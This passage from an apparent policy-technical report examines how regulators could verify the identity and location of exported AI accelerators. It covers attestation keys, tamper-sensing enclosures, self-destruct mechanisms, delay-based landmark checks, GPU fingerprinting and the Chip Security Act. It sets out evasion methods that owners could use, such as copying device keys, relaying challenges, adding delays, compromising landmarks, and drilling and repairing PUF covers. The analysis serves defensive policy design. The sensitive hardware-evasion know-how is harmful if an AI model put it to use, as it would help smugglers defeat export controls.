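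Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing processors. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware repairs. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on 5th Gen Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, and recommends it against attacks that create duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM. This mode probably won't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks only record data and don't alter anything the processor could detect.

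A chip designer could avoid much of this cost by keeping the attestation key, and every calculation that uses it, in on-chip memory, since signing a report needs very little space. This would protect the report's signature but not a large workload in external memory, so it would be enough to prove a chip's identity and firmware but not how a developer trained a model.

### Binding the CPU to the GPU

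To prevent GPU reports from being relayed, a verifier has to know that the CPU and GPU are in the same server. A regulator could register each GPU and its CPU as a pair at installation, then reject any GPU report that arrives with a report from a different CPU.

Checking registered CPU-GPU pairs would make large-scale cheating more expensive. Suppose an owner has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers of eight. If the regulator accepts any genuine Intel CPU, one stolen key is enough for all the servers. If it checks the registered pairs, the owner has to extract a key from at least one CPU in each server.

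Registration would not make any single forgery harder, because an owner with the registered CPU's key can imitate that CPU. The GPU could also include in its signed report the identity of the CPU it is connected to. But the owner could use the stolen key to imitate the CPU to the GPU as well, so the CPU's key would still need protection from extraction.

### Proof of who holds the machine

Another defence is to check which organisation holds a processor, or whether it is in a trusted data centre. Sakurai compares the main designs, some of which are older than TEE.fail:

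- AMD lets registered cloud companies load a special signing key into their processors, so that a report shows which company runs the machine.
- Intel proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements in 2026, in which the owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique number.
- Data Center Execution Assurance links the processor's report to a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Reading the TPM takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the TPM has weaknesses of its own.
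- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Members may visit the machine or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a new entry needs a majority vote.

Sakurai's own design resembles Intel's but also covers AMD and Arm processors. An organisation signs the unique numbers of its processors, and the verifier compares them with the number in each report. An attacker who steals the key of a processor outside the organisation cannot use it to impersonate one of the organisation's processors, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different number. In a prototype, every operation took less than 10 milliseconds.

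The design assumes that the organisation is honest and keeps attackers away from its machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach them. An owner under suspicion could truthfully certify that a server is in its own data centre and then attach an interposer to it. A regulator would need the certificate to come from someone else, such as an inspector who has examined the server.

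Proof of Cloud comes closer to this, because a single owner cannot add a machine to the register. But an inspection shows only that a server was intact that day. The regulator would still need an enclosure or seal that reveals or prevents tampering between visits, and separate evidence that the machine has not moved.

### Revoking a stolen key

If the regulator learns that an owner has extracted a key, it can reject all further reports that depend on that key's certificate. Sakurai notes that revocation through the manufacturer begins with a report to the company and may take time. The regulator should therefore keep its own list of rejected chips, which it can update immediately.

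Detecting the theft is harder, because a forged report looks the same as a genuine one. The regulator could check whether the same chip identity appears in two places at once. This would catch an owner who used one CPU's key to answer for hundreds of servers, but not one who stopped the real chip from responding and answered each challenge only once.

On Intel and AMD processors, a security update brings new attestation keys, so a verifier can require the update and reject the old keys. But an owner with an interposer can extract a new Intel key after the update, and one who has a Milan processor's root secret can calculate the new AMD key without touching the machine again.

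Nvidia cannot give an H100 a new device key, so a chip whose key has leaked can never again prove its identity by attestation. The regulator would have to decide whether the owner may keep using it, and if so, rely on physical inspection to find out where it is.

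## Detecting and responding to physical tampering

Voltage faults, laser probing and memory interposers all require the owner to get equipment onto the hardware or very close to it. An enclosure can make this harder, preserve evidence of tampering for an inspector, or trigger a response before the owner reaches the circuits. Banks have protected small security computers this way for decades, but an AI accelerator is much harder to enclose.

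### What an enclosure can sense

The simplest protection is a seal across the joint of a case. An owner could replace a plain seal with a copy, so a better one has a random pattern, such as glitter set in clear resin. Inspectors photograph the pattern at installation and check the seal against the photograph on later visits. Copying the pattern is very difficult, but the owner may find a way to lift the original seal and put it back. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being discovered.

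A conductive mesh is a set of thin tracks that zigzag across the inside of the case. A circuit checks that current still flows and raises an alarm if a drill cuts a track. The spacing determines the smallest hole that the mesh is sure to detect. If the tracks and the gaps between them are each 100 micrometres wide, a hole 300 micrometres across always cuts through at least one track, but a slightly smaller hole may only nick two neighbouring tracks.

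If a tamper-detection circuit checks only the resistance of its conductive tracks, an owner can measure a track and bridge the damaged part with a matching resistor. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes a design that instead measures capacitance, the ability of two separated conductors to store charge. The values are tiny and nearby objects affect them, so it is harder to repair the damage without being detected.

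*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2025) proposes another method, which is to send a short electrical pulse along the mesh and record its reflections. The circuit uses inexpensive parts, yet according to Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026), it detected a probe touching a track and could distinguish two copies of the same mesh. Hackaday considers a bypass possible, but only with great skill and custom equipment such as a non-conductive drill bit. The circuit also responded to temperature changes, which could cause trouble inside a hot server.

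Radio waves can cover a larger space. In *Enclosure-PUF*, Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte use how the waves travel through a whole computer to check whether anybody has disturbed it. They say the method is easy to add to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne caution that tests of one radio prototype used only metal probes.

### Keys derived from the enclosure

Most high-security enclosures need a battery to detect intrusions while the device is off. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that a battery makes shipping and long storage difficult, and that a circuit designed to save battery power cannot measure the enclosure very sensitively.

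A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need for a battery by calculating a key from small manufacturing differences in an object. Immler and colleagues built one into a flexible cover about a quarter of a millimetre thick. The cover contains two layers of 16 electrodes each, which cross to form 256 measuring points. A circuit compares neighbouring points to get 128 differences, rounds them, and combines the results into a key. That key encrypts the protected device's firmware and secrets. The device never stores the key, so reading its memory while it is switched off does not reveal it.

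As a toy example, suppose three measurements are 34, 52 and 19, and the circuit rounds them to the nearest ten and keeps the tens digits, 3, 5 and 2. If noise later changes the measurements to 33, 53 and 18, the digits stay the same. If a drill changes the second measurement to 68, the digits become 3, 7 and 2, and the key is wrong. The real design also stores correction data that repairs a few wrong values without revealing the key.

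An owner who drills through the cover while the device is off would face these checks:

1. The hole sets off no alarm, because no circuit is running. A 0.3-millimetre drill cuts at least one electrode in each layer.
2. When the owner restores power, the circuit tests every electrode and finds that some no longer conduct. Normally the device stops here.
3. If the owner has somehow disabled that test, the circuit compares the capacitance at each point with its original value. A change of more than 15 per cent of the average capacitance raises an alarm.
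4. If this also fails, the circuit tries to rebuild the key from the damaged cover and gets the wrong one.
5. The wrong key cannot decrypt the firmware, so the device does not start.

If the owner drills while the device is running, the same electrodes detect the damage and the device erases its decrypted secrets. The measuring circuit also sends the main system a continuous signal, and the main system treats any interruption as an attack.

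The team measured 115 covers and drilled through several, disabling the tests in steps 2 and 3 to study the key. For each damaged value, an attacker has at best about a 1 in 11 chance of guessing the original, equivalent to 3.46 bits of uncertainty.

| Damage to the cover | Values changed, out of 128 | Part of the key that the attacker must guess |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole near the start of an electrode | 127 | Nearly all of it |
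| One 0.3 mm hole near the middle | 47 | At least 80 bits |
| One 5 mm hole, repaired with thin copper wire | 18 | 62 bits |
| One 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | About 28 bits |

The last result shows the limit of the design, because a computer can quickly guess eight values, which takes at most about 214 million (11^8) attempts. Immler and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that anybody could read the other 120 values through such a small hole. The capacitance comparison in step 3 would have detected both repaired holes, so the attacker would also have to disable that comparison inside the chip that performs it.

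The 5-millimetre test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The team opened the target chip in advance, left out the heatsink, and repaired the inner electrodes before mounting the cover. X-ray images showed the mesh but not the values from which the key is derived. The team did not test prying the cover off, which it considered impractical. The designers ran the tests themselves. They aimed for security comparable to level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-2, which is below the top level.

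Temperature changes are a further difficulty. Each difference supplied about 5.2 bits with fine rounding, but the team used coarser rounding to tolerate changes in the environment, which reduced this to 4.18 bits. A cover around an accelerator that alternates between idling and full load would also need to tolerate large temperature changes.

### Erasing keys and destroying chips

Early security modules were designed to erase their keys by cutting the power to their memory when somebody opened the lid, but this does not always work. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson describes a module that had held the same master keys for years. When it was switched on again, about 90 per cent of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys. Memory chilled below about −20 °C can also keep its contents for several seconds without power, so better modules have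 temperature alarms.

Erasing an AI chip's device key would not stop the chip from computing. To make tampering disable the chip, a designer could encrypt firmware that the chip needs to start, using a key derived from the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne point out that a capable attacker would have to obtain this firmware only once to use it on every chip, and that one employee of the manufacturer could leak it. They also note that rebuilding a key from a PUF may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

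Permanent destruction avoids the problem of leaked firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it:

- Capacitors can send a surge of voltage through critical circuits. A manufacturer could add these to an existing design without changing the main chip.
- Antifuses are connections that a high voltage closes for good. A chip with thousands or millions of them would stop working if the tamper circuit closed them, but the designer has to build them in from the start.
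- Nanothermite is a reactive material that a small electrical pulse can ignite on the chip's surface. They call this option more experimental, although some military devices already destroy their memory chips with thermite.

The sensors, the mechanism and the wires between them have to be inside the enclosure. Otherwise the owner could cut a wire and then open the enclosure. The mechanism also needs stored energy. If its capacitors slowly lose their charge and no battery keeps them charged, the owner could unplug the chip, wait, and open the enclosure without triggering the mechanism.

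### The IBM 4758 and FIPS 140

Hardware security modules provide the best public record of strong physical protection. The IBM 4758, a leading model of the early 2000s, had solid aluminium shielding around its electronics. A plastic sheet with four overlapping zigzag patterns of conductive material surrounded the shielding. The sheet was embedded in a chemically similar resin, so anybody who cut into the resin would have had trouble finding the conductive tracks. Anderson and his students worked on the module from 2000 to 2005 without finding a way to attack its hardware.

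It was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. Level 3 requires a hard enclosure or coating and, if the module has removable covers, a circuit that erases the keys when somebody opens them. Level 4 requires the module to detect penetration from any direction, erase its keys immediately, and protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages. Anderson says that experts could often break level 3 devices easily, and that many of the better products fell somewhere between the two levels.

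A level 4 certificate does not guarantee a particular strength of tamper protection. Immler and colleagues examined an HP Atalla module with both level 3 and level 4 certificates. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. The module's mesh was a single loop with tracks and gaps 1 millimetre wide, while the envelope IBM used on a later module had a maximum spacing of 0.3 millimetres.

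Most successful attacks on high-end modules left the enclosure intact. Mike Bond and Anderson found that a programmer with access to the 4758's host computer could make the module's banking software leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in a Gemalto module by testing an emulator that came with its development kit. They used the flaw to install their own firmware on a real module and could then extract all its secrets.

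Attackers have also defeated weaker physical barriers. Some early products had sensing wire embedded in epoxy. An attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away, then connect new wires to bypass the sensing wire. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to expose a chip protected by such wires while the chip was still running on its battery.

Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and know of no public break of any of them. They do not know how well these devices would resist an attack by a state.

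Heat is the main reason this record does not transfer directly to AI chips. A security module uses so little power that its maker can wrap it completely and embed it in resin. Even so, IBM specified an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for the 4765, a successor to the 4758. Nvidia's B200 accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, and a layer of resin around it would trap that heat. The accelerator also needs much faster connections to other chips than a security module does.

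### The FlexHEG enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal puts the accelerator and its guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure. In the version they consider more robust, the processor controls the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. It can monitor and block this traffic, and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure.

If the data sent over the cables is encrypted, an owner who taps a cable cannot read the data or alter it undetected. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, while encrypting all traffic to its main memory would take 11 per cent. It is therefore better to keep the memory inside the enclosure than to encrypt its traffic.

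**Cooling.** The barrier can go between the chip and its cooler if it is very thin and conducts heat well. Otherwise the cooler goes inside the barrier, and air or liquid has to cross it. Removing 1,200 watts with a coolant that warms by 10 °C would take about 6,000 litres of air a minute but less than 2 litres of water, so liquid cooling should need much smaller openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest a sealed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the edge of the enclosure. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, with radio sensing to detect changes in its shape.

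Opening a server for repair gives its owner an opportunity to tamper with the chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would have about 2,000 interruptions a year, though many would not require anyone to open a server. Anderson warns that a maintenance engineer could disable a module's sensors on one visit and extract its keys on the next.

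A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack, but it is more likely to contain a broken part. If each accelerator has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight has a 34 per cent chance of containing a failure, and a rack of 72 has a 98 per cent chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the enclosure after a few failures. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in a grid like that of Google's chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between others.

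**Power loss.** A battery can keep the sensors running during a power cut, but the designer must decide what happens when it runs low. If the enclosure stops monitoring, the owner can wait until then and open it undetected. If the enclosure destroys the chip instead, a long power cut could ruin an innocent owner's cluster. A key derived from the enclosure helps because the device can check for damage when the power returns.

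**Guarantee processor.** Payment companies sometimes required bank modules to support new commands, which Anderson says introduced new weaknesses across all the modules in use. FlexHEG is meant to accept new rules after delivery, so each update would need a check for commands that an owner could combine in harmful ways.

In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use, but the enclosure had not yet been built. They estimated that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, and recommended that an outside team try to break the result. It is unclear whether anyone has since built such an enclosure for a data-centre accelerator, or whether independent researchers have attacked one. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against attackers as capable as states as a problem that needs more research.

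### False alarms among 10,000 devices

A sensor sensitive enough to detect a fine drill may also respond to heat, vibration or electrical noise. Anderson says temperature is the worst problem. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and some modules his team bought online had erased themselves before they arrived. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically ship such modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs.

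Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure, and each enclosure has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year. The rate is illustrative, since no measured rate for an accelerator enclosure appears to be public. The cluster would have about 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. If each one destroyed the chip inside and nobody replaced it, the owner would lose about 297 chips over three years without having done anything wrong.

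Now suppose the owner tampers with 10 of the devices in one year and the sensors detect 95 per cent of these attempts. Inspectors would receive about 110 alarms, of which only 9 or 10 would be genuine. They would have to examine the hardware after each alarm, because the owner could claim that any real attack was another false alarm.

Additional sensors make the enclosure harder to defeat but can cause more false alarms. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling just one. If each enclosure had five such sensors, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm a year, the cluster's total would rise to about 490 false alarms a year. A designer could reduce this number by requiring two sensors to agree before triggering the response, but an attacker might then need to disable fewer sensors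 to defeat the system.

Grouping chips in a shared enclosure means that each false alarm can destroy more of them. With 72 accelerators per enclosure, the same cluster needs about 139 enclosures. If each enclosure has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per year, the cluster would have only one or two a year, but each could destroy 72 accelerators. The average loss would still be about 100 accelerators a year.

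These calculations assume that alarms are independent. But a cooling failure could set off alarms in thousands of enclosures in the same hour, so a regulator should ask for both the average alarm rate and tests of a whole rack during such a failure.

### Inspections or automatic destruction

After a false alarm, a tamper-evident enclosure needs an inspection and perhaps a new seal, while a self-destructing one requires replacing the accelerator. Tamper evidence is also quicker to develop. Like CNAS, Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with it, partly because companies will probably develop stronger protection themselves to prevent theft of their AI models.

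Automatic destruction still works after an owner has expelled the inspectors, and it makes practice expensive because each failed attempt to open an enclosure destroys a chip. To obtain 10,000 working chips, an owner who could open four enclosures out of five without triggering destruction would need 12,500, and one who succeeded only once in five attempts would need 50,000. Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

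A self-destruct mechanism also creates a new danger for the chips' owner, because a rival state that found a way to trigger it remotely could disable an entire data centre. Customers would have good reason to refuse such chips unless they could examine the design and were convinced that nobody else could trigger the mechanism.

For most chips, automatically erasing the device key and relying on inspections seems better than automatically destroying the chip. The accelerator would survive a false alarm, and the regulator would know which chip to examine because its reports would stop. If inspectors found no tampering, they could install a new key so that the chip could attest again. This would require a design that accepts replacement keys, which the H100's fuses do not. Automatic destruction makes more sense for chips going to places where inspectors may later lose access, but only after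 independent teams have measured its false-alarm rate and the cost of defeating it.

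## The threat to location verification

In a location check, the regulator verifies the signature on a chip's reply, as in ordinary attestation, and also measures how long the reply takes to arrive. The delay limits how far away the signer can be. The check therefore locates the device key, and it locates the chip only if the key has never left the chip.

### Distance from delay

The regulator needs a landmark, which is a server at a known place near the data centre. The check then has four steps:

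1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock, then checks the signature and the certificates behind it.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the signer is within 1,000 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and both routing and signing take time.

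Suppose a chip's export licence lists its location as Kuala Lumpur, about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A chip on Hainan would need at least 19 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur over fibre. Even a radio link, whose signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, would need nearly 13 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan.

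The landmark has to be close to the chip. A reply from Kuala Lumpur to a landmark in Tokyo would take at least 53 milliseconds, and a reply that slow could also come from most of China. Even a short delay can be ambiguous near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark there does little to show which country the chip is in.

Satellite navigation would be more precise than delay-based verification, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that its signals can be faked and often cannot get through data-centre walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers the delay-based method precise enough for export controls and estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

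Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes a higher estimate to the same institute: 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks, and doing the same might reduce the cost. Both sums are small compared with the value of the chips.

### A copied key in the approved country

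Now suppose the owner has extracted chip 4,117's device key, copied it to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, and shipped the chip to Shenzhen. The landmark sends its challenge, and the computer answers in 3 milliseconds. That response time correctly shows that the signer is within 300 km of the landmark. More landmarks would locate the computer more precisely, but their measurements could not distinguish it from the chip.

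Timing does defeat the simpler trick of relaying the challenge. If the key is still only inside the chip, the computer in Kuala Lumpur has to forward the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and wait for the signature. The round trip adds at least 25 milliseconds over fibre, so the reply arrives too late.

To pass the timed check with the chip abroad, an owner must therefore compromise the landmark or extract the chip's key. Nobody appears to have publicly extracted such a key from a data-centre GPU.

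### Evasions that leave the chip alone

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so extra delay only makes the chip look farther away. This helps a cheating owner if the regulator excuses late replies as network congestion, or estimates the chip's position by comparing delays to several landmarks. In the second case, the owner could shift the estimate by adding different delays to different replies. A regulator can avoid this by using each delay only to set a maximum distance between the chip and that landmark.

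The regulator may want to subtract the chip's signing time from the measured response time. If it subtracts 5 milliseconds and the owner gets the chip to sign in 1, the owner gains 4 milliseconds, which allows the chip to be 400 km farther away than the regulator calculates. The regulator should therefore subtract only the shortest time in which any device could produce the signature.

A chip cannot respond to a location check while it is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship. A smuggled chip cannot respond either if its new owner never connects it to the landmarks. Keeping a chip offline is the easiest way to evade verification, and it works unless the regulator has a complete list of chips and follows up on any that don't respond.

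Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 registered chips are offline for repairs at any time. If 200 others were smuggled away and stopped responding to location checks, the regulator would at first struggle to tell them from the 1,000 under repair. The smuggled chips would stand out once they failed to come back online, but if the regulator allowed 30 days for repairs, the smugglers would have that long to disappear.

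The owner could also attack the landmark. Someone who controls a landmark can report a false time, and someone who copies its private key can set up a second "landmark" next to the smuggled chips and sign accurate measurements as if they were taken at the real landmark's location.

| Evasion | Does the owner have to tamper with the chip? | What the regulator sees | Most useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
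| Copied device key | Yes, once for every chip | Prompt, valid replies | Inspection, or a fingerprint that the owner cannot copy |
| Relay to a chip abroad | No | Valid replies that arrive too late | A nearby landmark and a strict time limit |
| Deliberate delay | Usually not | Valid replies that arrive too late | The same time limit, then an inspection |
| Chip switched off, stored or never connected | No | Nothing | A complete register, then an inspection |
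| Compromised landmark | No | Prompt, valid replies | Several landmarks with independent operators |

### Revoked keys and duplicate identities

Revoking chip 4,117's copied key makes the computer in Kuala Lumpur useless, but the chip in Shenzhen keeps working.

Landmarks can help the regulator detect two devices using the same chip's identity. If landmarks 3,000 km apart challenge the chip at the same moment and both receive valid replies within 10 milliseconds, at least two devices must hold the key, since no point is within 1,000 km of both landmarks. The check misses a chip in Shenzhen that never answers challenges, but it is more likely to catch one that an honest company later buys and registers.

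### Fingerprints of GPUs

No two GPUs are physically identical, so a regulator could try to recognise a chip by its physical characteristics instead of its key. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small manufacturing differences to tell apart GPUs in computers and phones through a web browser, and found the method robust to changing conditions. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) applied the idea to Nvidia's H200, a more advanced version of the H100.

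The fingerprinting program makes a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs between GPUs, and the program records it as the fingerprint. The verifier supplies a number, the seed, that changes the delays and which threads compete, so the owner can't answer a new seed with an old recording. The verifier has to measure each GPU's response to many seeds before the GPU is sold.

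Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs for registration and the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match of two test runs identified it every time.

With so few GPUs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second result extends down to 98.5 per cent. At that rate, a check of 10,000 chips would misidentify 150, and mistakes would probably be more likely with more GPUs. Tee and Happel also haven't established whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes.

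Timing is a bigger problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas the location check depends on milliseconds. If the running time varies by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km. An owner could then leave a relay in Kuala Lumpur, let the real chip in Shenzhen compute the fingerprint, and hide the extra 25 milliseconds in the normal variation. Making the program run 1 per cent faster would also hide the delay.

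Registration would also take about seven hours per chip, assuming one new seed a day for three years and eight runs per seed. The scheme fails if the owner can simulate the chip quickly enough not to need it, and Tee and Happel say that only repeated attempts to break the scheme could settle whether this is possible. For now, fingerprints seem more useful to an inspector, who could run the program on a GPU in the room and check that it is the registered one. The inspector's presence would then establish the chip's location, instead of the timing of its response.

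### Inspections and the CSET comparison

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 5 per cent of a site's chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 60 chosen at random from the register, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If 1 per cent are missing, they need to ask for about 300 for the same chance. They should make each chip sign a challenge, since smugglers can change a label.

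The owner must not know the inspection date far in advance. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, so an owner could prepare. An owner with missing chips could borrow others for the day, though the signed replies would reveal the substitution unless the owner had also copied the keys.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University, compares location verification methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favors landmark pings, with physical inspections to investigate leads, over other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by video or post. Pings also become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. The study describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial" and predicts that it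 will generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention.

CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before the Commerce Department requires any of them. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and having a certified third party run the landmarks. The last two measures address evasions that need no tampering, but they would not help against a copied key.

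### What the Chip Security Act requires

The first version of the Chip Security Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and listed inspections and company certifications as alternatives to pings. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

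Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the text for inclusion in the defence bill that June. The amendment sets these deadlines, counted from the day the Act becomes law:

- **210 days:** Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require.
- **One year:** Commerce issues the final rule, and exported chips need a mechanism that can reliably verify whether somebody has diverted them.
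- **Two years:** Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms.
- **Up to two years after that assessment:** Commerce may make the stronger mechanisms compulsory.

Stronger protection could therefore take four years to arrive after the Act, longer than the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI chip. But the two-year assessment must estimate what it would cost to tamper with the chips or circumvent the mechanisms "at-scale". That is the right thing for a regulator to estimate, and it would be better to do so before choosing the first mechanism.

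Some duties weakened during drafting. In the March version that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks and evidence of tampering, but in the June amendment it "may include" one. Commerce may also waive requirements that unduly burden American competitiveness, subject to further conditions.

The amendment says it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes this as an explicit ban on kill switches. The wording is narrower than a ban, because it leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged. The hardware clause is another reason to expect the first location checks to rely on existing chips.

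By 11 November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package, after minimal changes. Congress still had to release the package and vote on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

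Enforcement may be modest. The Congressional Budget Office (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026) expects the committee's version of the bill to need ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031. It lists their work as regulations, licences, unlicensed exporters and reports, but doesn't include a programme of inspections abroad.

### The dispute over tracking

Sponsors of the Chip Security Act argue that export controls mean little if nobody knows where the chips go. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative Huizenga says the bill would spread the best existing security practices. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, says exporters need confidence that chips will not reach the Chinese military. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions two recent sets of criminal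 charges, one involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. According to Infobae, Nvidia has called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's own capacity.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement chip tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

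The H100 demonstration makes it hard to argue that location verification is infeasible when chip owners cooperate. However, no public trial appears to have tested it on thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat.

Opponents also fear lost sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill with the 1998 controls on satellites, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He warns that customers may likewise choose Chinese chips. The amendment partly addresses this concern by raising the question of whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under looser controls.

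China objects to the possibility of hidden control over chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) records that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. A landmark ping doesn't require a backdoor or a kill switch, and it doesn't read the customer's data.

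Still, foreign governments have reason to dislike a mechanism that reveals the location of their computing power to the US government, especially as Foster also wants chips to require licences.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access. A researcher found a serious flaw in Clipper in 1994. The comparison is loose, because Clipper was designed to let the government read messages, while a ping reveals only a distance. But any new firmware that responds to outside messages can contain mistakes, which is a good reason to keep it small and open to review.

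### Fleet Intelligence and the determined owner

Nvidia has meanwhile introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia (2026) describes it as an open-source program that customers install on the computers hosting their GPUs. The program sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud and can check their firmware through attestation. Nvidia presents it mainly as a tool for finding faults and idle hardware.

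On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas AI cloud companies must use the agent, and promised to check sites after delivery. Nvidia said more than 100,000 GPUs were already covered, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is roughly the number in one frontier training cluster.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported earlier that month that cloud companies in the region had to use the software to become official Nvidia partners. Use was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has announced no penalties for companies that do not comply.

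A determined owner could defeat the agent. It runs in an operating system the owner controls, so the owner can change its reports without affecting the GPU's attestation. Publishing the agent's code helps honest customers check that it does not spy on them, but doesn't prove that a particular server runs the published version.

Attestation makes it harder to fake a GPU, but it does not show where the GPU is unless there is a strict time limit. An agent in Malaysia could forward a challenge to a GPU in China and return the GPU's genuine signature without extracting its key. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's software estimates location partly from network delays. If the software times only the agent's own replies, this relay would succeed.

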